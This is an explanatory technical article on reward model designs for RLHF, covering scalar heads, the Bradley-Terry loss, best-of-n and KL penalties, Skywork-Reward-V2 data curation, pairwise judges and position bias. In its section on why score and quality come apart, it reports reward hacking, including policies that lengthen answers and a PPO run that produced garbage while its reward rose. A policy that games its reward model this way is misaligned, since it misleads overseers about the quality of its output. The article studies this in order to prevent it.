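# Reward model designs for RLHF: scalar heads, pairwise judges, multiple objectives and ensembles

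## What a reward model does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a correct answer to check against, such as summarizing a text, explaining an idea or politely refusing a request. Lambert notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people find it much easier to say which of two such answers is better than to write the better one. But a training run produces far more answers than any team could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores the answers the language model writes from then on. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

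Two OpenAI papers set the pattern for RLHF in language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used nearly the same steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows general instructions. Both projects began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate human-written answers. The later steps depend on human comparisons of model outputs.

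### From a comparison to a score

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, the prompt is a post by a twenty-year-old man who is nervous about his first ever date and wants tips. The next day, he will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. The responses are two model-written summaries of the post. The first mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. The second mentions that this is his first ever date, that he is cycling there, and that he feels a bit nervous and excited. A labeler reads the post and both summaries, then picks the summary that would better serve a reader who never sees the post. If she picks the second, it becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected response.

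Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by asking labelers to rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Other interfaces let labelers rate how much better one response is on a graded scale, or mark a tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the answer to which response won, so the training data doesn't include the strength of the preference.

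The human preference data used to train a reward model is noisy. The InstructGPT labelers had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but they agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the preferences of labelers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers outside it with 69.6% accuracy. The models were therefore about as good at predicting a labeler's choice as another labeler's choice would have been.

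Policy training needs something that a comparison does not supply, which is a value for one response on its own. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, goes through the algebra. Write p = exp(r), so that the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)). The result is:

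P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If, for example, a reward model scores the second beach summary 1.2 and the first 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the second is 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives high probability to the choices in the preference data. The next section describes the loss used for this.

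The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and both OpenAI teams shifted their trained reward models' scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that a single number per response is enough. It therefore cannot represent intransitive preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one score in proportions that nobody explicitly chose.

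### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. For the beach post, the developer might sample sixteen summaries and keep one.

Even this moves the output away from what the model would ordinarily write, and there is a standard measure of how far. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a new distribution of responses and the original one is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of their two probabilities. For best-of-n it is at most

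log n − (n − 1)/n

and a short derivation shows why. Rank all possible responses by score, and let u be the fraction of the original distribution that lies below a given response. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives the formula. The value is exact if no two samples ever tie or repeat, and too high otherwise, which makes it a bound. It grows slowly. Sixteen samples cost about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a thousand samples correspond to about 6 nats and 60,000 to about 10.

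Best-of-n pays for its n samples every time a user asks something. Reinforcement learning pays once, by changing the policy so that it produces high-scoring responses at the first attempt. The objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The prompt is x, the response y comes from the policy π, and π₀ is the supervised model from which training started. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. For one sampled response, the KL penalty deducted from the reward is β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). If the policy now gives the beach summary twenty times its original probability, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the summary loses 0.3 points of reward. Most implementations add the reward model's score at the end of the response but spread the KL penalty over the individual tokens (the word fragments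 that the model generates one by one), as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy, which might otherwise collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact theoretical solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this form as an idealised model of reinforcement learning in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. When one response outscores another by β, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e. The size of the reward gap therefore matters here, whereas best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards.

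In practice, developers approach that solution through many small updates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that two common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage, the amount by which a response's reward exceeds what was expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which both OpenAI teams used, trains a second network to predict the reward and makes a response more probable when its actual reward exceeds the prediction. It also limits each update so that the policy stays close to its recent version. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with those of the group. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt therefore has no effect, which suits a reward model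 whose zero point is arbitrary.

### Why score and quality come apart

A reward model is trained mostly on comparisons between the supervised model's own responses. Each update in policy training then moves the policy's responses further from the text that the labelers judged. Ackermann and colleagues point out that collecting more of the same comparisons does not fix this. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly can only approximate them, and training produces the approximation that works best on the supervised model's responses. A different approximation would work better on the policy's later responses, but more of the old data would not produce it.

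Gao and colleagues use length as a simple example. Suppose that the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. A reward model can fit that data by scoring length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, and keeps getting reward for them even after the extra length stops helping.

The most direct way to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. The InstructGPT procedure allows for this, though most of its comparison data came from supervised models. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that have become more likely under the current policy. Their method outperformed standard PPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without new labels.

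Some of the gap between the score and true quality would appear even if the model kept producing the same kind of text, because picking the highest score tends to favor responses that the reward model overrates. If the score is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed, then the fraction of any score gain that is real equals the true reward's share of the score's variance. When the noise and the true reward have equal variance, half the gain is real. This kind of noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the score but cannot make it fall. Where quality does fall, Gao and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar text is the main cause.

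Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits reward model errors to get high scores without giving better responses. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), an early PPO run on court rulings produced empty lines, random characters and broken word endings, while the reward rose and the KL divergence increased sharply. A labeler would easily have rejected those summaries, but no labeler reviews outputs during PPO training. The researchers rescaled the rewards to mean zero and standard deviation one to stabilize training, but the policy still learned slowly, which they attributed to PPO's cautious updates.

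Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it by training a series of policies under progressively weaker KL penalties and asking labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

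Having people judge every such policy is expensive, so most measurements of overoptimization use a model instead. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A policy trains against a proxy, and because the gold score takes little compute, the experimenters can track the supposed true quality at every step. The section on testing discusses the resulting curves.

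A gold reward model is itself a language model with a scoring layer, so it may share blind spots with its proxies that people don't have. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that the setup also leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

In the same reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It made the gold score level off earlier, as stopping the run would have done. According to the paper, this finding may depend on the settings of those runs. The penalty can still be useful, since stopping in time has some value, but the result means that it does not correct the reward model's errors.

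How far a policy can safely move from its starting point also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, increasing it further brings no gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and the plain logarithm 99.0%, so the exact shape remains unsettled. The evidence that returns diminish steeply is much clearer, since a straight line explained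 only 57%. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples and did not train a policy.

### Four designs

Reward models that learn from comparisons differ in their inputs and outputs. A model with a scalar head, which is a linear layer on top of a pretrained language model, takes a prompt with one response and outputs one number. A pairwise judge takes a prompt with two responses and outputs either which is better or the probability that the first is better. Some versions write a critique first. A model with several objective heads takes a prompt with one response and outputs a separate number for each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. An ensemble passes the same input to several reward models or heads trained for the same target and combines their scores into one reward, for example by taking the mean or the minimum.

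These four designs can overlap. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts reward models by type into single-response scorers, classifiers that take pairs or return several scores, and models that generate their verdict as text. It covers ensembles separately, among the remedies for reward models that generalise badly, which makes sense because the members of an ensemble can be scalar models, pairwise judges or multi-objective models.

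Anyone choosing a design needs to know what signal it produces, how much labor and compute it requires, and which errors it removes or leaves. The signal has to fit the training method, because an ordering is enough for best-of-n but PPO needs a number on a usable scale. Labeling took thousands of labeler hours in the Reddit project, and the reward model also has to run on every response sampled during policy training. Errors are the hardest to assess in advance. Averaging several models can cancel mistakes on which they differ, but if they all learned from the same comparisons that longer is better, their average will reward length too.

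## Training a linear scoring head on a language model

The scalar head is the most common of the four designs, and the early RLHF systems used it. To build one, a developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number. After training the model on pairs of responses, the developer shifts and rescales its scores before reinforcement learning starts.

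In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on people's comparisons of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Stiennon and colleagues later applied the method to text by adding a randomly initialized linear head to their supervised summarization model. The InstructGPT team did much the same, and used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy.

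### Replacing the output layer

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, the hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. In ordinary use an output layer turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary about 128,000 tokens, so the output layer holds roughly 525 million weights. The scalar head that replaces it needs 4,096 weights w and a bias b:

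r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the response, usually the end-of-sequence marker. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state depends on the entire prompt and response. Software pads the shorter texts in a training batch, so Lambert's reference code looks up the last real token of each text to keep the head from scoring the padding.

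### The loss and its gradient

Write Δ for the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model the labeler's choice had probability σ(Δ). Maximum likelihood training looks for the weights that make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. For one pair the loss is

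L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

Its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), and the chain rule gives the gradient for the model's weights θ:

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · (∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r))

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. A training step goes against the gradient, so it raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The size of the step depends on 1 − σ(Δ), the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome. For the head alone, the bracket is simply the difference between the two hidden states. The bias b cancels out of Δ, so this loss never trains it.

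Take the two beach summaries again, with scores of 1.2 for the chosen one and 0.4 for the rejected one. Then Δ is 0.8, the preference probability is 0.69, the loss is 0.37 and the gradient weight is 0.31. Other gaps give these values:

| Score gap Δ | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
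| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The loss falls as the gap widens but never reaches zero. If three quarters of all labelers would prefer summary A, the expected loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. But a dataset usually holds only one label for each pair, and repeated training on that pair can keep lowering the loss by pushing the gap past 1.1. Lambert says that most developers train for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

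Rankings make the problem worse because each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so even one pass over shuffled pairs updates the model on the same text eight times. The InstructGPT team found that this caused overfitting, so they put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. Averaging also kept prompts with long rankings from counting more than others.

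### Comparing scores across prompts

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Add any quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt to both scores, and the gap does not change:

(r(x, y_c) + C(x)) − (r(x, y_r) + C(x)) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

The loss is the same for every choice of C(x), so the training data does not determine each prompt's offset. The offset depends on the starting weights and on how the model generalises. If a summary of the beach post scores 1.2 and a summary of a court ruling scores 3, the higher score does not mean that the second summary is better.

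Prompt-specific offsets don't affect best-of-n or GRPO, because both compare only responses to the same prompt. The offsets also cancel when a developer compares two policies by their average scores on an identical set of prompts. They can distort a fixed cutoff, such as keeping every response in a dataset that scores above 2, because the rule may select prompts with high offsets. PPO's second network can learn to predict the offset from the prompt, but until it does, some responses get credit only because their prompts have high offsets.

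Subtracting one average from all scores, as both OpenAI teams did, removes a constant shared by all prompts and leaves the differences between prompts in place. A penalty on the squared sum of the two scores deals with those during training:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ · (r_c + r_r)²

where r_c and r_r are the chosen and rejected scores and λ is a small coefficient. For the beach pair the sum is 1.6 and its square 2.56, so with λ at 0.01 the penalty adds about 0.026 to the loss. Lowering both scores by 0.8 gives 0.4 and −0.4. The gap is still 0.8 and the preference loss still 0.37, but the penalty is now zero. With several pairs for one prompt, the best offset is the one that puts the average midpoint of the pairs at zero.

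With the centring penalty, a score of zero means roughly "as good as the usual training response to this kind of prompt". If the training responses to a hard mathematics question were all wrong and those to an easy one were all right, both sets would still centre on zero. The penalty therefore makes scores comparable across prompts as measures of relative quality but not absolute quality. Centring also matters for ensembles that take the minimum or variance of several scores, because members with different offsets would seem to disagree.

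The scale of the scores also matters because the effect of the KL coefficient β depends on it. Developers commonly score a sample of the starting policy's responses, then subtract the sample's mean score μ from every later score and divide by the sample's standard deviation s. Dividing the reward by s has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying β by s. A developer who replaces the reward model but keeps β fixed may therefore unintentionally change the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

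### Choosing the backbone and how much of it to train

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained baseline models on 90% of a public set of about 80,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used some of the same backbones and the same basic loss but trained on 26 million pairs. Both papers report accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several responses.

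| Backbone | Accuracy (%) after about 70,000 pairs | Accuracy (%) after 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 22.4 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 72.2 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 84.1 |

Larger backbones do better in both columns. Model family also matters. At 8 billion parameters, Llama beats Qwen3 by 20 points on the small dataset and by 6 on the large one. On held-out pairs from the small dataset, the same two models scored 92.6% and 90.3%, so those scores alone would have hidden most of the difference. It makes sense to try two families at one size before moving to a bigger model. More and better data also seems to make up for a great deal of size, since the smallest Qwen3 model trained on 26 million pairs beats the 8B one trained on 70,000. The two columns are only roughly comparable, however, because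 learning rates and length limits differed.

Developers usually train the backbone along with the head. Training the head alone takes much less compute, because the developer can compute and store every hidden state once, then fit a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, is between the two.

A head on a frozen backbone can use only the distinctions that the backbone already represents. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) separates learning features from fitting the head in a toy model. A small network is first trained to find the one hidden direction in its input that the reward depends on. Those weights are then frozen and the output layer is fitted. The guarantees for the second stage hold only if enough of the network's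 units learned the direction in the first. The inputs are random vectors and the labels are numbers rather than comparisons, so the result does not quantify how much full fine-tuning gains on a language model.

### Wrong labels, shortcuts and margins

The gradient weight that speeds up learning from mistakes also magnifies the effect of wrong labels. If the model rightly prefers one response by 3 points and the labeler accidentally clicks the other, the gradient weight is 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a correct label on the same pair. One wrong label therefore affects the gradient about as much as twenty correct ones. Systematic disagreement can instead lead reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format, as happened when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed in early experiments that Liu and colleagues describe as under-studied.

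Some developers change the loss to make use of how strongly a labeler preferred a response. The Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m)

With a margin of 1, the beach pair's loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80 and its gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.55, so training widens the gap between their scores more strongly than it would without the margin. In Lambert's example, a pair of responses rated 5 and 2 gets a margin of 3. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin term after its benefit shrank with scale.

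Ratings are also an unreliable source of margins. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out that two annotators who agree on the better response may still rate it inconsistently. They propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, and using the reward gap of the weaker one as the margin for the stronger. In their main tests, this raised accuracy by about 8 points over the nearest alternative when the sampling gave weak preferences equal weight, although accuracy on strong preferences fell. Those tests used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, and took the stronger-or-weaker labels from existing scores, so it is still unclear how much a scalar head would gain.

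A margin can also come from something other than the labeler. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop reward models from favouring long or flattering answers. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response alone, which should be easier when the response addresses the prompt. When the chosen response has the lower reconstruction error, their loss requires a larger reward gap, as a margin would. For a 9B Gemma 2 model, accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The reconstruction error can mislead on safety data, where a proper refusal can look off-topic, so they switch the term off when the chosen response looks much further off-topic than the rejected one.

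Modifying the loss doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on the 27B version of Gemma 2 and found that every variant with a modified loss had a lower average benchmark score than the original. They limit the claim to that family, but they kept the plain loss for their own models and focused on the data.

### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the quality of data

Public preference data is plentiful, but adding more of it does little to improve reward models. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of the popular public datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the best single dataset. The Skywork team then gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to identify the reliable labels.

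The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. For each pair, a language model described the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators checked these notes and labelled some of the pairs, using search engines and language models for help but making the final judgments themselves. These human-labelled pairs formed the gold set. In each round, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the gold set to find its weak spots. For each gold pair the model got wrong, the team added up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each one it got right with probability p, they added 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.69 meant three new pairs. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

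The second stage was fully automated. It kept pairs whose original label agreed with the best reward model so far and used the language models to relabel the others. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-checked labels. About 26 million pairs remained.

Fewer than twenty annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 a label. The total was about 100,000 labels, a tiny share of the final dataset. Yet in a test of the first round, human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had the notes, guidelines and tools.

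The project produced eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 8B Llama model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The 1.7B model averaged 75.2. The 8B model was also much less affected by style. On a test where the worse answer has the more polished presentation, it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 54% for the earlier 70B model.

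An experiment on an early version of the data, with 16 million pairs, separates the effects of quality and quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set did not improve the reward model. But 290,000 curated pairs were enough to outscore the earlier 70B model, and the score kept rising as the team added more of them.

One variant also used discarded pairs with the labels reversed, and its average rose to 88.6. The team used language models and reward models to identify the wrong labels and did not check the reversed pairs by hand. Language models also helped make the labels in some of the benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from agreement between models. The standard 8B version matched human judgments 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge.

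The new 8B reward model also worked as a training signal. A supervised Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. It averaged 40.9 after reinforcement learning with the new reward model, but 31.6 after reinforcement learning with the team's previous 8B reward model. The section on testing discusses whether benchmark accuracy predicts such results in general.

### Coherent scores at every token

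The standard loss trains only the score at the last token. A developer can apply the head to earlier hidden states, but the scores are close to noise. Nikulkov cut pairs of responses off halfway and found that ordinary reward models picked the better response 48% to 60% of the time, depending on the backbone.

Temporally coherent reward modelling, Nikulkov's remedy, trains the score at each token to predict the final score. With r_k for the score after token k and r_K for the score at the end, it adds two sums to the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

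0.01 · Σ (r_k − r_K)² + 0.1 · Σ (r_{k−1} − r_k)²

The first sum pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. In both, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts only the earlier one. The mean of a set of outcomes minimizes the average squared distance to them, so r_k moves towards the average final score of training responses that begin in the same way. In reinforcement learning, such a forecast is called a value function, which PPO's second network has to learn.

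With Qwen3 32B as the backbone, accuracy at the halfway point rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed, from 93.5% to 93.6%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 51.1% to 84.7% at the halfway point. Qwen3 1.7B improved far less, from 52.3% to 57.6%. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the coherent model's score dropped sharply at the 10 and then partly recovered.

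The same reward model can also replace PPO's value network, which forecasts reward. In runs with Llama 3.1 8B, using one frozen model for both scoring and forecasting cut peak GPU memory by 27%, from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes, and the time for each training step by 19%. A version that trained a LoRA adapter for the forecasts saved as much memory but no time. The policy trained with the adapter was about as good as one trained the standard way. A judge model preferred the adapter version's policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the standard policy in 34.3%. The evidence on the quality of the frozen version's policy is weaker because it comes from a separate reward model's scores.

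The intermediate scores are forecasts based on how the training responses continued, so they can become less accurate as the policy changes. Their accuracy also depends on the subject of the training data. On a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, a version trained on mathematics reached an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions) of 44.9, compared with 23.7 for a version trained on general preferences. The best model trained on step-by-step labels reached 78.3, but it is also nine times as large.

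### What a single number keeps and loses

A scalar head scores each response separately. A developer can compare any two responses to the same prompt by their scores, and can store those scores for reuse, so comparing a seventeenth summary with sixteen earlier ones takes one more run of the reward model.

That convenience depends on putting all responses to a prompt in a single order, which rules out the intransitive preferences described earlier.

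The policy also receives the score without any estimate of its reliability. The preference probability is not such an estimate, because a value of 0.5 may mean either that labelers would split evenly on two familiar kinds of answer or that the training data contained nothing like either answer.

A scalar score also doesn't show why a response received it. A correct but curt answer to a medical question and a warm but vague one might both score 1.2. Coherent token scores can show where in a response the score rose or fell, but not whether accuracy, tone or length caused the change.

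## Training a judge that compares two responses

A pairwise judge reads the prompt and both responses in one input, so its attention layers can relate a phrase in one response to the matching phrase in the other. With the two beach summaries, the judge can use the fact that only one mentions a first ever date. A scalar head must already have learned how many points that detail is worth. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) argues that direct comparison matters most when strong language models wrote both responses, because the differences are then small. It also matters for short responses, where a few words can decide which one is more helpful or harmful.

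The judge's output compares two responses, so a developer who needs a reward for a single response has to convert it. The next section covers that conversion.

### Taking the verdict from a head or from a letter

Jiang and colleagues built a judge named PairRanker, which later papers usually call PairRM. Its input is the prompt, the first response and the second response, each preceded by its own marker token. A Transformer encoder processes the whole sequence and produces a vector at each marker. A small network then scores each response using the prompt's vector and that response's vector, and the judge's verdict is the difference between the two scores. Both scores depend on the whole input, so the same response can score 1.2 when compared with one response and 0.3 when compared with another.

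PairRanker was trained on answers from 11 open models to 100,000 instructions. Automatic similarity metrics, not people, provided the labels, and the answer closer to a reference text counted as the better one. Five random pairs per instruction were enough for training. On separate test instructions, where ChatGPT had compared all 55 pairs of answers, PairRanker's rankings correlated better with ChatGPT's than those of rankers that score one answer at a time.

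The printed formula for PairRanker's loss contains only the term −log σ(s) for the winner's score s, so a model could minimise it by giving every response a high score. Anyone reimplementing PairRanker can prevent this by adding −log(1 − σ(s)) for the loser's score s, or by applying the sigmoid to the difference between the two scores.

A judge can also do without a new head. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, fine-tuned T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The input was a post followed by summary A and summary B, and the target output was the letter of the better summary. To get a probability from such a model, a developer takes its raw scores for the two letters, l_A and l_B, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

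P(A wins) = exp(l_A) / (exp(l_A) + exp(l_B)) = σ(l_A − l_B)

Each raw score is the dot product of one row of the output layer with the final hidden state h, so the difference is (w_A − w_B) · h. The letter verdict is therefore also a linear classification head, but it starts from the model's existing weights for the two letters instead of the random weights a new head would have.

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct letter's probability. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises −log σ(P(A) − P(B)) when A is correct, and adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two letters close to one. If two thirds of labelers prefer A, the usual loss is lowest when P(A) is 0.67. The alternative is lowest when P(A) is 0.85, because the two probabilities then differ by log 2, or 0.69. Both losses still rank A first, but a developer who reads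 P(A) under the alternative as the share of labelers who prefer A would overestimate the majority.

Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with a single-response model of the same size, trained on the same data. The judge picked the labeler's choice 73.2% of the time and the single-response model 71.3%. However, the single-response model learned to output "Good" for every winning summary and "Bad" for every losing one, so a middling summary that won one comparison and lost another received contradictory labels. Zhao and colleagues describe both accuracies as similar to that of the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, which was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of these labels. The judge's advantage over a scalar head could therefore be smaller than the 1.9 points measured here.

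The judge also produced a better training signal. Zhao and colleagues used each model to rank samples from a 770-million-parameter policy and trained the policy on the resulting pairs. People preferred the judge-trained policy's summaries to those of the earlier project's 6-billion-parameter PPO policy in 66% of comparisons. The policy trained with the single-response model won 56%, and only the first result was statistically significant. Both new policies wrote somewhat longer summaries than the PPO policy, and after controlling for length, all three had similar win rates.

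### Checking for position bias

A judge's verdict often depends on the order of the two responses, though it should not. In a model that processes text from left to right, the second response's hidden states can draw on the first response, but not the reverse. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses within each pair during training. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the output remains highly asymmetric even after shuffling, but does not report how often verdicts change.

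A developer can measure this by running each pair twice. Let p be the probability that the first response wins when A comes first, and q the probability that the first response wins when B comes first. The combined estimate is:

P(A beats B) = (p + (1 − q)) / 2

Let p be the judge's probability that the first response wins when A is shown first, and q the same probability when B is shown first. The combined probability that A beats B is the average of p and 1 − q. If p is 0.90 and q is 0.30, A wins in both orders and the combined probability is 0.80. If p is 0.70 and q is 0.60, the judge picks whichever response is shown first, and the combined probability is 0.55. Averaging this way guarantees that the estimates for "A beats B" and "B beats A" add up to one.

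Averaging hides the disagreement between the two runs, so the developer should also record the share of pairs on which the verdict flips. The average of p and q over many pairs shows which position the judge favours, and a value of 0.65 means it favours the first. A value near 0.5 with many flips suggests that the judge is inconsistent but has no overall position preference. Flips on pairs that labelers found easy are the most worrying, because a tiny change in probability can flip a nearly even pair.

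If the position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes it exactly. Jiang and colleagues' PairRanker does this in effect, since its default ranking adds up score differences from both orders. For the pair that flipped, the log-odds are 0.85 for A in one order and −0.41 in the other. Their average is 0.22, a probability of 0.555, so the choice between the two formulas makes little difference here.

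### The three-annotator cycle

A pairwise judge can represent the intransitive preferences that a scalar head rules out. The classic case is the Condorcet paradox, named after an eighteenth-century French theorist of voting. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

- Annotator 1 puts A over B over C.
- Annotator 2 puts B over C over A.
- Annotator 3 puts C over A over B.

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The preferences therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3, even though every annotator is consistent.

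A Bradley-Terry model could give these probabilities only if r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) all equaled log 2, or 0.69, but the three differences always sum to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. There, the pair with B pulls A's score up as hard as the pair with C pulls it down, and the same balance holds for B and C. Because the loss is convex in the scores, no other fit does better. The model predicts 1/2 for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. A judge that outputs 2/3 for the preferred response in each pair has an average loss of 0.637.

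The gain in accuracy is modest. Of the three annotators' nine pairwise choices, a scalar model that ranks A over B over C matches five, and a perfect pairwise judge matches six.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study when a reward function can represent majority preferences, meaning only that it gives the higher reward to whichever response in a pair more than half of labelers prefer. They prove that if no pair is split evenly, such a function exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

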